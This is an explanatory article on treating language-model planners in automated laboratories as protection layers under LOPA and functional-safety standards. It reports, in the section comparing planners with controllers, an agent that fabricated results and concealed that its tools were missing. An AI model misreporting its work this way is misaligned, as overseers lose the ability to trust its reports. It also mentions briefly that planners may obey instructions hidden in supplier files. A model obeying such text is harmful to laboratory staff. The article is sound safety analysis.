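# Language models as a protection layer in automated laboratories

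## How do layers of protection work, and what does a language model do in an automated laboratory?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use such laboratories to search through large numbers of possible recipes. Increasingly, researchers control the equipment through a large language model, a program trained on text that can also write code and operate other software. A model that turns a research goal into steps for the equipment is called the planner here. Its output causes physical events, such as a pump starting or a hot plate heating up. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a false sentence as merely undesirable, but a wrong command in a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard.

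Chemical plants have dealt with such hazards for much longer, and process-safety engineers use layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often they cause harm. LOPA multiplies the frequency of a triggering event by the failure probability of each independent safeguard, such as a relief valve or an emergency shut-off. A planner might refuse a dangerous request or notice a fault, which raises the question of whether it could be assigned a failure probability too. Little published work joins the two fields, so answering that question requires combining rules from safety standards with measurements from laboratories, and inferring the rest.

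### From request to result

RoboChem-Flex is a small modular laboratory for flow chemistry, in which reagents react while they move through a tube. Robotic samplers pick up the reagents, syringe pumps push them through a reactor under a lamp, and an instrument analyses what comes out. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected this platform to a planner running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and gave the planner a reaction to improve over five days.

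The operator wanted a high yield (the share of starting material that becomes product) in a light-driven reaction that attaches a trifluoromethyl group to a molecule, with some weight given to greener conditions. The operator supplied files listing the available chemicals, their concentrations and the permitted ranges. The planner used these files to set up a search over seven variables, including the choice and amount of catalyst, the time in the reactor and the light intensity. The operator's table allowed any intensity from 0 to 100 percent, but the planner found in the platform's live description of its hardware that the lamp had only five settings, and it restricted the search to those.

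A second session of the model wrote a Python program to run the equipment, so the planner did not control it minute by minute. The planner picked six varied experiments to start with. After those, a statistical routine called a Bayesian optimizer proposed each new set of conditions by fitting a curve to the results so far and looking for the most promising next point. The program sent the conditions to the platform, waited, and alerted the language model only when something changed or went wrong. The platform was in use for 34 hours in all, while the model and its tools ran for 2 hours and 16 minutes. No model was running for at least nine-tenths of the time the platform was in use, so the planner could respond to a fault in those hours only if other software alerted it.

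A service called RoBridge runs on the robot's own computer, between the program and the pumps. It accepts one campaign at a time, rejects requests that conflict with the robot's recorded state, and checks the proposed conditions against what the hardware can do. No chemistry starts until a technician on site has certified which vial is in each position. Larger laboratories also have scheduling software at about this point in the chain to divide instruments among several workflows.

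The lowest layer of software consists of drivers, small programs that translate general commands into signals for a specific device. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a planner reaches them. The planner selects a named command, such as dispensing a volume, and fills in the values. The software checks that the command exists, that the inputs are complete and of the right type, and that the values are within the allowed range. A messaging system then carries the command to a service next to the instrument, which runs driver code that engineers have reviewed and that the planner cannot rewrite during an experiment. Sensor readings and errors travel back the same way. Writing the drivers is slow. According to *LAP* (2026), the software of the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, manages 28 devices of 16 types, and each type needed its own hand-coded adapter.

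On RoboChem-Flex, the main feedback came from a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, which measures how much product has formed. Its analysis software marks a reading as failed if the signal is too broad, and the campaign program withheld failed readings from the optimizer. One experiment failed this check twice. The planner advised against another automatic attempt, but the operator asked for one, and the third run passed with a yield of 45 percent. Over 23 valid experiments, the best yield rose from 30 to 59 percent. A human-directed campaign on the same platform reached 71 percent in 50 experiments.

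### What such laboratories do in 2026, and what people still do

*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, from assisted operation to full autonomy. It places a few platforms at level four, where design, execution and analysis proceed with minimal human help. Even minimal help can involve a lot of human work. In the five days on RoboChem-Flex, the operator sent 69 messages, about three for every valid experiment, and work stopped for almost two days while people prepared hardware.

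The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks works on a much larger scale at its Boston laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 design mixtures for making protein outside living cells. After a format check, scheduling software called Catalyst turned the designs into instrument runs, and robotic arms and a transport track moved the plates. In six months the laboratory ran 480 plates with almost 30,000 different mixtures, and the cost per gram of protein was 40 percent below the best published figure. People mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents. They also reformulated stock solutions when repeat measurements disagreed, and between rounds they improved the cell extract on which the process depends.

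Automated laboratories sometimes run for long stretches without supervision. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let a planner choose which samples to inject into an analytical instrument, after a researcher had approved the method, the permitted samples and the number of injections. The longest interval without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, in which the planner submitted 13 samples. The software refused 12 requests, all within the first 52 minutes. During those 52 minutes, the researcher also raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly into the database, bypassing the approval step.

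People still have to deal with physical faults in automated laboratories. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out at the A-Lab at night, work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. *LAP* describes a 17-day campaign at the A-Lab as unattended, but according to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), people at the laboratory still did the cleaning and refilling and handled hardware faults. "Unattended" therefore seems to mean that nobody chose the experiments by hand.

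A language-model planner can now use equipment that has no computer interface. In *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs for a robot arm that turned the knob of an ordinary hot plate while a camera read the display. The system prepared two samples of a conductive gel in a four-hour procedure that included two hours of heating at 60 °C. A human operator refilled liquids, exchanged vessels and changed cables on request. Separate software with fixed rules blocked any arm movement faster than 30 degrees per second or beyond the limits of the joints.

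Humans also help by checking the model's reasoning. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign of 160 experiments in which a language model made silent errors that only human inspection caught. On this evidence, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) is fair to conclude that such systems can close parts of the experimental loop within a bounded apparatus, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a general scientist that works unattended.

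### The LOPA calculation

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) began inside chemical companies in the 1990s. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives a first-hand history, as Bridges and Dowell were principal authors of the first LOPA textbook. Early standards for automatic shutdown systems would have set a minimum grade of shutdown for a given severity of accident, with little regard for the plant's other safeguards. Companies wanted a way to show that their existing safeguards were enough. Several published their methods in 1997, and attendees at a conference that October agreed that the subject needed a book. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published it in 2001. Engineers have probably carried out several million LOPAs since.

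Each analysis covers a single scenario, made up of one cause and one consequence. "The thermostat sticks and the vessel bursts" and "a technician sets the wrong temperature and the vessel bursts" are separate scenarios. Each needs its own calculation, because a safeguard that works against the first may be useless against the second.

The cause is called the initiating event, and the analyst assigns it a yearly frequency. Training slides by the consultancy Kenexis, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, list typical frequencies. An ordinary control loop fails about once in ten years. A person makes an error about once in ten years in a monthly task and about once a year in a daily one.

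Against the cause stand the independent protection layers. Each is a safeguard able to stop the scenario by itself, whatever caused it and whatever the other safeguards do. Each has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when it is needed. The frequency of harm is then

**harm frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ**

where *n* is the number of layers. Harm occurs only if the initiating event happens and every layer fails, which is why the probabilities multiply. The multiplication is valid only if the failures have nothing to do with one another.

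The analyst compares the calculated frequency with a tolerable one, which the organisation sets according to the severity of the harm. Kenexis uses one in 100 per year for a first-aid injury, one in 10,000 for a severe injury, one in 100,000 for a single death and one in a million for several deaths. If the calculated frequency is higher, the scenario needs more protection.

Engineers often use the risk reduction factor, which is one divided by the PFD, so a PFD of 0.1 gives a factor of 10. A safeguard's credit is the amount of risk reduction an analysis attributes to it, and many companies count one credit for each factor of ten. Analysts can then add credits instead of multiplying PFDs, and Bridges and colleagues note that adding one, one and two requires no special software. They intend the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

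Under the Kenexis rules, a safeguard counts in the formula only if it is specific to the hazard, independent of the cause and of the other layers, auditable, and able to reduce the risk by at least a factor of ten. Training and preventive maintenance are useful but do not qualify.

### A heater whose thermostat sticks

Suppose an electric heater warms a closed steel vessel of solvent, and a thermostat holds it at 60 °C. The thermostat sticks, the heater stays on and the solvent boils. Pressure builds until the vessel bursts and severely injures the technician beside it. The apparatus is invented, but the numbers are typical values from Kenexis.

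A stuck thermostat is a failure of an ordinary control loop, so the initiating frequency is 0.1 per year. The tolerable frequency for a severe injury is 0.0001 per year. The safeguards together must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000.

During the day there are two layers. In the first, a separate sensor sets off a high-temperature alarm and the technician switches off the power. This layer has a PFD of 0.1. The second is a relief valve on the vessel, which opens if the first layer fails and has a PFD of 0.01.

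0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The vessel just meets the target, but at night nobody is there to hear the alarm. An analyst may credit a human response only if the alarm sounds in a place that is always staffed, the person there has a procedure and training, and about 20 minutes remain before the danger arrives. Without that layer, the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 per year, which is ten times the target. A separate over-temperature cut-out with a PFD of 0.1 would bring it back to 0.0001 per year.

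Bridges and colleagues advise against multiplying the estimated risk of injury by factors such as the small chance that someone is in the room. In real accidents, people have often been in the danger zone, sometimes because they had come to deal with the fault.

The relief valve may also be less reliable than assumed. The first LOPA textbook gave an example PFD of 0.001 for such valves, but the committee for a 2015 companion volume concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely. If there is a shut-off valve in the same pipe, someone may leave it closed, and several companies found such valves closed 1 to 4 percent of the time. The committee's rule is to assume a PFD of 0.1 for this arrangement until the site proves by audit that it does better or installs something more reliable. With that value, even the daytime vessel misses its target by a factor of ten.

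### The order of the layers

Engineers usually list the layers in the order in which an accident would meet them.

| Layer | What it does | On the heated vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Removes the hazard or makes it smaller | A heater too weak to boil the solvent |
| Ordinary control | Keeps the equipment in its normal range | The thermostat |
| Alarm with human response | Calls a person who can act in time | The high-temperature alarm and the technician |
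| Safety instrumented function | Brings the equipment to a safe state automatically | The separate over-temperature cut-out |
| Relief device | Lets pressure escape | The relief valve |
| Containment | Limits the harm after a release | A blast shield and a spill tray |

Unlike the other rows, the first removes the scenario. If the heater cannot boil the solvent, there is nothing left to multiply. The second row corresponds to a plant's basic process control system, the ordinary controller that keeps equipment running normally and is not built as a safety system. It can count as a layer when something else caused the problem. In the example, the thermostat is the cause, so it does not count.

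A safety instrumented function is a dedicated sensor, logic unit and shut-off. It is one kind of interlock, a device that blocks or stops an action when a set condition is not met. Interlocks are also built into ordinary controllers, where they share hardware with the equipment's daily operation and are credited with less risk reduction.

This scheme has no separate row for a planner. The closest layer is ordinary control, because on platforms like RoboChem-Flex the planner chooses the conditions that the ordinary controllers then maintain. The planner is one step further from the equipment than those controllers.

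### Safety integrity levels

Safety instrumented functions come in four grades, the safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions that only rarely have to act, the bands are these.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

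Kenexis credits each function with the least protection its SIL band allows, so a SIL 1 function counts as 0.1 and a SIL 2 function as 0.01. LOPA is now the preferred way to decide which level a plant needs. The same slides give the example of a distillation column in which a control valve wrongly closes once in ten years and the pressure rises. A relief valve reduces the frequency of an explosion to 0.001 per year. The target is 0.00001, so the frequency must fall by another factor of 100, which requires a SIL 2 function on the Kenexis list. The proposed function has three pressure sensors and closes two valves in the fuel line of the column's heater when any two sensors read too high. Either valve can cut off the heat on its own.

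An installed shutdown system may be less reliable than its safety integrity level (SIL) suggests. The standards for these systems base the level on the instruments alone. Bridges and colleagues object that this omits human errors, such as leaving the function switched off after a test or calibrating all three sensors wrongly in the same way. They want layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to count everything that can defeat the function, and they warn that a SIL 3 design may perform at SIL 1 once such errors are included.

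## Is the planner a cause of accidents, a safeguard, or both?

A planner can have different roles in different LOPA scenarios. If the planner sets a heater too high, its error is the cause. If a thermostat sticks and the planner cuts the power, it acts as a safeguard.

Human operators can also both cause accidents and guard against them, and process-safety engineers have rules for this double role. Many appear in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a 2009 report that British regulators and fuel companies wrote after an overfilled petrol tank led to an explosion at the Buncefield depot, north of London. The rules concern people, so applying them to a language model is an inference.

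### Four jobs for a model

| Job | Entry in a LOPA | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | Initiating event | A wrong or missing step can start the scenario |
| Reviewing someone else's plan | Usually neither, but it can lower the initiating frequency | The review is independent, effective and on record |
| Watching the experiment | Neither by itself, but it can be part of a layer | Something must also decide what to do and do it |
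| Responding to an alarm | A protection layer, in principle | The model did not cause the problem |

The fuel-storage report's list of human initiating events includes miscalculations, omitted steps and material sent to the wrong tank. A planner can make all of these mistakes while issuing well-formed commands. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for self-driving laboratories, uses the term "cognitive-to-kinetic cascade" for a model's error that passes through the software and causes physical harm.

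A reviewing model reads a plan before it runs. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) gave language models the code for a pipetting robot and 22 written rules, such as using a fresh tip between a DNA sample and a control that should contain no DNA. The best score on 24 test protocols was 0.97, where 1 would mean no missed faults and no false alarms. Each planted error broke one of the listed rules, so the score does not cover hazards missing from the list. Under the fuel-storage rules, an analyst may assume a lower initiating frequency because of such a cross-check if it is a formal step in the procedure. It remains an open question whether a second model is independent enough to qualify.

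*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) summarises a complete protection layer as "detect – think – do", so watching is only part of a safeguard. The AEGIS system covers all three steps, as it monitors the pipette through a camera and can pause the robot. In live tests it caught a missing tip five times out of five and an incomplete dose of coloured liquid three times out of five. It missed all five incomplete doses of water, which barely showed up on camera. The robot took about 13 seconds to stop, which may be soon enough to save a batch of samples but too late to prevent a spill.

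General-purpose models have done worse at this job. In *LabRobFail* (2026), four open models from 2024 and 2025 detected failures by laboratory robots with 47 to 60 percent accuracy. Better vision would not solve the whole problem. As *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out, a missing signal can mean a fault, a genuine negative result or an ambiguous measurement, and only an independent physical reference can distinguish them.

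An alarm layer has four parts: a sensor, a signal, an operator and a device such as a valve. In a simple LOPA, none of them may be involved in the initiating event or in another layer. The operator must notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, choose a response and carry it out before it is too late to prevent the accident. A planner could take the operator's place when a thermostat sticks, provided it has a separate temperature sensor and a separate power switch. Even then, the standards would credit it with little risk reduction. On RoboChem-Flex, the layer would also include the software that activates the planner.

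### How often a planner starts an accident scenario

For human error, the fuel-storage report multiplies the number of times a person does a task each year by the probability of error each time. A weekly task with an error probability of 0.01 gives 52 × 0.01, or 0.52 initiating events per year. The equivalent for a planner is

**initiating frequency = plans per year × share of plans that are hazardous**

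If a planner writes 20 plans on each of 250 working days a year, and one plan in 1,000 would overheat a vessel, the initiating frequency is 5,000 × 0.001, or 5 per year. An ordinary control loop fails about 0.1 times per year. To match that rate, the planner could write only one such plan in 50,000.

The hazardous share applies to one scenario at a time, so a plan that would flood the bench does not count towards the overheating scenario. An analyst can count either programs or experiments, but must use the same unit for the errors. The choice matters because a single program on RoboChem-Flex ran a whole series of experiments, and one wrong limit could have affected them all.

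Equipment can break at any time, so analysts sometimes scale its failure rate by the fraction of the year in which a failure would matter. This adjustment does not apply to the planner. It can make an error only when it writes a plan, so the number of plans already accounts for idle time.

Published success rates are a poor guide to the share of plans that are hazardous, because an executable plan can still be dangerous. Xu and colleagues cite a test in an automated chemistry laboratory in which experts judged only 24.9 percent of 607 agent-written protocols executable. Many of the others may have been harmless, since a run stops if the plan calls for a missing instrument.

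### When the planner checks its own plan

Under the simplest rule in the fuel-storage report, if a person's error started the scenario, the analyst gives no credit for the same person responding correctly to a later alarm. In a podcast on the safety standards, Kenexis applies similar reasoning to equipment. If a faulty flow sensor caused the problem, the analyst cannot assume that sensor will start working again and trigger the shutdown. By this rule, a planner that wrote a dangerous step gets no credit for catching it.

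Unlike a broken sensor, a model may find its own mistake when asked to look again. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models correctly judged their own answers 70 to 87 percent of the time, and their revisions fixed more answers than they broke. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found the most consistent gains on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. A planner might therefore be good at comparing a temperature with a stated limit, but worse at noticing a dangerous reaction that nobody had listed.

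Self-checking is useful, then, and the LOPA should reflect that. The fuel-storage report treats an operator's self-checks as part of the operator's basic reliability. For a planner, this means splitting the hazardous share in two:

**initiating frequency = plans per year × share of first drafts that are hazardous × share of those that the self-check misses**

If the planner in the example misses one hazardous draft in five, its self-check reduces the frequency from 5 to 1 per year. Treating the self-check as a separate layer with a PFD of 0.2 gives the same result. The distinction matters because laboratories will usually measure errors in finished plans, after the self-check. If that measured frequency is 1 per year, adding the self-check as a layer counts it twice and lowers the estimate to 0.2 per year, a fifth of the correct value.

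Calling the check a separate layer also implies that it fails independently of the drafting, which is unlikely. Under the fuel-storage rules, a check has no benefit if the checker relies on the same wrong information that caused the error. A planner that took a wrong boiling point from a file will probably confirm it by rereading the file. On RoboChem-Flex, the planner caught an impossible range of lamp settings because it had a second source, the platform's hardware description.

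Tests with planted errors can make self-checking look better than it is. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Tsui of fourteen open models. The models could correct an error attributed to someone else but often failed to correct the same error in their own output, with an average "blind-spot rate" of 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" reduced that rate by 89.3 percent. A laboratory would therefore have to measure how often the planner misses its own errors, using the exact prompt the planner runs with.

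It would also have to repeat the measurement after changing the model. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested older models and found that the weaker ones corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper mistakes. If this is true of current planners, a better model will write fewer hazardous drafts but miss a larger share of them.

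The fuel-storage report does allow separate credit for recovering from one's own error, if a specialist analyses the type of error, the available warnings and the time left to act. The case for credit is strongest when the warning comes from outside the model. In the LabApprentice system of Xu and colleagues, the planner records an assumed outcome and then checks an instrument. In one run it recorded that the robot was holding a lid, but camera images showed the lid on the bench, and the planner had the robot pick it up again. Rereading the plan could not have provided that information. The planner still had to interpret the image, so the camera check was not an independent layer.

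### When a safeguard acts more than once a year

A planner that writes five dangerous plans a year also changes the calculation for the safeguards behind it. Each time a safeguard has to act counts as a demand. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic shutdown systems in process plants, sets the boundary between low and high demand at one per year. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with a car, whose air bags are in low demand while its brakes and steering are in frequent or continuous use.

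In low demand, the PFD of a simple device depends on how often it breaks and how often someone tests it. A fault may arise at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval:

**average PFD = dangerous failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2**

King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, takes a shutdown device that breaks 0.04 times per year and has a yearly test. Its average PFD is 0.02. With one demand every ten years, accidents happen 0.002 times per year. With 100 demands per year, the same multiplication gives two accidents per year. That is impossible, because the device breaks only once in 25 years and accidents cannot be more frequent than breakdowns. King's corrected formula is

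**accident frequency = F × (1 − e^(−DT/2))**

where *F* is the number of dangerous failures per year, *D* is the number of demands per year and *T* is the number of years between tests.

| Demands per year | Demands × average PFD | Corrected accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 per year | 0.002 per year |
| 5 | 0.1 per year | 0.037 per year |
| 100 | 2 per year | 0.04 per year |

When demands are frequent, a dangerous plan will probably reach the broken device before the next test finds the fault. The device's failure rate then determines the accident frequency, and the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is no longer useful. Reducing the planner's dangerous plans from 100 to 50 per year would then barely change the accident frequency.

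This limit applies to hardware that works until it breaks. A model that reviews plans can fail separately on each one. If it misses one dangerous plan in ten, it will miss about ten out of 100, however rarely the computer breaks down.

Testing more often is rarely a practical way to make the PFD usable. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, calculated that a pressure shutdown with 20 demands per year would need about 36 tests per year, or 359 if the target were ten times stricter. IEC 61511 still permits either measure in high demand, and King notes that using the PFD is conservative. In one oil and gas case with 22 demands per year, the PFD method resulted in a SIL 2 requirement where SIL 1 was enough.

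Later safeguards may still be in low demand. Lundteigen and colleagues suggest treating the failure of the high-demand safeguard as the initiating event and multiplying its frequency by the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) of the later layers. The calculation then no longer includes the planner's error rate. If an over-temperature cut-out fails 0.04 times per year and the relief valve behind it has a PFD of 0.01, the vessel bursts 0.0004 times per year.

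Real planners could easily exceed one demand per year. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, the software refused 12 requests in 52 minutes, although a refused request is not necessarily dangerous. Frequent demands can also be useful, because each successful shutdown tests the device. In an example from Foord and colleagues, a device acts 25 times per year against a common hazard and therefore has a PFD of only 0.0004 against a rare hazard.

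### How far a planner resembles a controller or an operator

The fuel-storage report defines the basic process control system to include the people who help keep the equipment in its normal range. A planner that chooses temperatures and flow rates would also be part of it. Under IEC 61511, even if such a system has a good record, an analyst may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless it meets the requirements for a safety system.

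The resemblance is limited, because a thermostat repeats one simple task and fails in a few familiar ways, such as sticking on, while a planner's errors are more varied. *AgentAM* (2026) tested a language-model agent for metal 3D printing with its software tools removed. In 80 percent of runs the agent produced invented results or unusable commands, and it never reported that the tools were missing. Engineers can set an ordinary controller to switch to a safe output when it loses its sensor signal, but a language model instructed to report a missing tool may still fail to do so.

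A human operator is a closer match in one respect, since people and planners both make errors task by task. Chambers treats the probability of human error as the operator's equivalent of a PFD. But a planner may write thousands of plans in a year, while an operator does a weekly task 52 times, so the same error probability produces many more initiating events. The planner also lacks an operator's senses. *Safe-SDL* notes that a trained chemist can recognise the early signs of a runaway reaction, whereas a planner depends on data from sensors and software.

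Specialists estimate human error by starting from a typical value for the task and adjusting it for conditions such as poor labelling or time pressure. These methods were designed for people, and even when they were applied to people, Chambers found optimistic claims and data from unrelated situations. Chambers also found it hard to show that an operator's safety tasks were independent of their control tasks. Before the Buncefield explosion, operators both controlled tank filling and carried out the measures meant to prevent an overflow. They kept both roles afterwards, but the sites added a final electromechanical layer.

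## How much credit do safety standards allow a model?

An analyst who counts a planner as a protection layer needs to assign it a probability of failure on demand (PFD). For the heated vessel with the sticking thermostat, the experiment may run overnight only if the planner gets enough credit, because without it the vessel would burst ten times as often as the target allows. If the planner has its own temperature sensor and power switch and is credited with a risk reduction factor of 10 (a PFD of 0.1), the vessel meets its target. If the planner gets no credit, its PFD is 1 and the laboratory needs a separate cut-out.

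The established safety standards give no figure for language models. The closest rule they contain concerns ordinary control systems.

### The limit of ten

Clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511-1 limits an ordinary control system used as a protection layer to a risk reduction factor of 10, so its probability of failure on demand can be no lower than 0.1. Ed Marszal, who runs Kenexis and sits on the American committee for the standard, says in the company's podcast that most procedures for layer of protection analysis had used this limit since the early 1990s. The rule is still current, as IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), a pack of the whole series, contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment.

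Marszal's example is an industrial furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes overheat and can burst. A safety system will shut off the fuel, but restarting the furnace is slow and expensive, so many companies program the ordinary controller to act first by turning the flame down to a minimum until the flow recovers. A company can claim that this function reduces risk by a factor of 10 if it documents the function and tests it often enough to show that the equipment performs that well.

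The clause does not mention language models, so applying it to a planner is an inference, but a higher claim would be hard to justify. For instruments and software, a risk reduction factor above 10 requires a safety instrumented function built to the standard. A model outside such a system deserves no more credit than an ordinary controller, and it usually has a much shorter track record. Comparing the planner with a person also gives a factor of 10, since the technician's response to the vessel's alarm had a PFD of 0.1.

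The limit applies to the whole layer, and the model is only one part of it. The sensor, the network and the power switch must work too. If the parts fail independently,

**layer PFD = 1 − (1 − hardware PFD) × (1 − model PFD)**

If the hardware has a PFD of 0.05 and the model misses one fault in ten, the layer's PFD is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.145, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 7. For the layer to reach a factor of 10 with this hardware, the model could miss no more than about one fault in 19.

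Crediting a planner also doesn't spare a laboratory the extra work that IEC 61511 requires for very dangerous processes. According to a Kenexis article on the 2016 edition, a company that relies on instruments alone to reduce a risk by a factor of 10,000 or more must reconsider inherently safer design and non-instrument safeguards, such as relief valves. It must also look again for faults that could disable several instruments together. If it still needs the full reduction from instruments, it must calculate the effect of those shared faults. A planner that reads sensors and operates switches is presumably an instrumented safeguard, so adding one with a factor of 10 to a shutdown system with a factor of 1,000 would bring the total to 10,000 and trigger these duties.

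### Seven attributes, applied to a laboratory

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) allows any device, system or action to be an independent protection layer, which could include a language model. CCPS also lists seven core attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Marszal requires a similar set of seven before crediting an ordinary control system with a factor of 10. The CCPS list does not cover language models, so the laboratory examples here are inferences.

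The planner's independence from the thermostat depends partly on wiring. If both use the same thermometer and it reads 20 degrees too low, the thermostat overheats the vessel while the planner receives a normal reading. Giving the planner a second thermometer removes this weakness, though clauses 9.3.4 and 9.3.5 of IEC 61511-1 contain further rules on shared equipment.

A layer has functionality if it can do what the scenario requires in time. A planner like the one on RoboChem-Flex, which is inactive most of the time, would fail this test unless other software activated it soon enough.

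Integrity concerns the most risk reduction the design can deliver. The AEGIS camera system could barely detect water, so it should get no credit as a safeguard against a missing dose of a clear solvent, no matter how capable the model interpreting the images is.

Many planners run on an outside company's computers, which makes them less reliable. If the laboratory's internet connection drops while the thermostat is stuck, the planner cannot cut the power. A local timer could switch the heater off whenever the planner stops responding, but the analyst should then credit the protection to the timer.

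Auditability requires that an inspector can check that the safeguard works. The laboratory can keep every sensor reading, prompt and command, and once a month it can feed the planner a false high temperature and record whether the heater turns off. A similar test works well for a relief valve, because a valve that opens at the right pressure on the bench will probably open at that pressure on the vessel. But a planner that reacts correctly to a plain high reading may react differently when the same reading arrives in the middle of a long experiment with a confusing error message.

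Access security protects a safeguard from unauthorised or careless changes. The database edit that raised the injection limit in the laboratory of Liu and colleagues was harmless, but someone could bypass the approval step in the same way to raise a temperature limit. A planner is also vulnerable to text hidden in a supplier's file, which it may follow as an instruction.

Management of change means someone reviews and approves each modification before it takes effect, but a technician can normally replace a relief valve with an identical one without a new safety review. The provider of a hosted model may change the software without changing the model's name, which leaves the laboratory with test results for a model it no longer uses. Editing the planner's instructions also makes earlier test results out of date.

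A laboratory can solve much of this by running a fixed version of the model on its own computer, with a separate sensor and switch, and restricting who may change it. It also needs to check functionality and integrity for each scenario. Auditability is the hardest attribute to satisfy, because a log of good responses is weak evidence of how the model will respond to new situations.

### Technology classes and usage levels

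ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, addressed AI in safety systems in a technical report, TR 5469, which offers guidance but sets no binding requirements. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When the report appeared, mature safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly prohibited it.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can verify it.

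- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and tests that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

A separate scale describes how a safety system uses the technology. The laboratory examples in this table are inferences.

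| Usage level | Role of the AI | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | A model that cuts the heater's power |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that tells a technician that a safety sensor has drifted |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A model that writes code for a cut-out |
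| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function that cannot decide automatically | A model that writes code for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner whose choice of temperatures changes how often the cut-out must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that summarises papers on a computer with no link to the equipment |

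Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. Class II technology needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. No adequate methods were known for class III technology at those levels when the report appeared. Existing standards suffice for any class at level D, because the AI cannot influence the safety function. At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows only models that finish learning before use, which rules out a planner that keeps retraining itself on the laboratory's results.

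TR 5469 does not name language models, but it describes deep-learning models, which include language models, as more likely to be class II or III. The ordinary code libraries that run them can be class I. A general-purpose planner seems to fit class III better than class II. Class II requires that the properties that matter can be identified and that there is a way to verify them, but a planner may receive almost any goal, file or error message, and nobody can specify the correct response to each in advance.

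A model with a single narrow task is easier to justify as class II. A laboratory could give a fixed model the temperature readings from one vessel and allow it only two answers, "continue" and "stop". Engineers could then specify the right answer for every temperature. But a threshold switch could do the same job, and engineers already know how to verify one. A narrow model would be more useful for a hazard that a simple sensor cannot recognise, such as a leak visible only on camera.

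The usage level can also depend on how much credit an analyst gives the planner. Level C includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A planner that sometimes cuts the power fits level C if the vessel meets its risk target without the planner. If the vessel needs the planner's tenfold risk reduction to meet the target, the planner's failure becomes critical, so the planner belongs at level A1.

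Even at level C, the scheme provides no adequate methods for a class III planner. Almost any planner that chooses temperatures affects how often safety devices must act, which is the report's example of level C. The classification only illustrates how such a scheme could work, so it does not forbid these planners, but it gives laboratories a reason to move them towards level D by separating them from the safety functions and limiting their behaviour.

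### Standards still in draft

Binding rules for AI are being added to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Industry-specific standards such as IEC 61511 build on it. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. In the draft third edition, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the scope of Part 1 includes class I software, and class II software in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope does not list class III. According to IEC (2026), Part 4 of the new edition formally defines the three classes, and the draft of Part 1 refers readers to TR 5469 for details.

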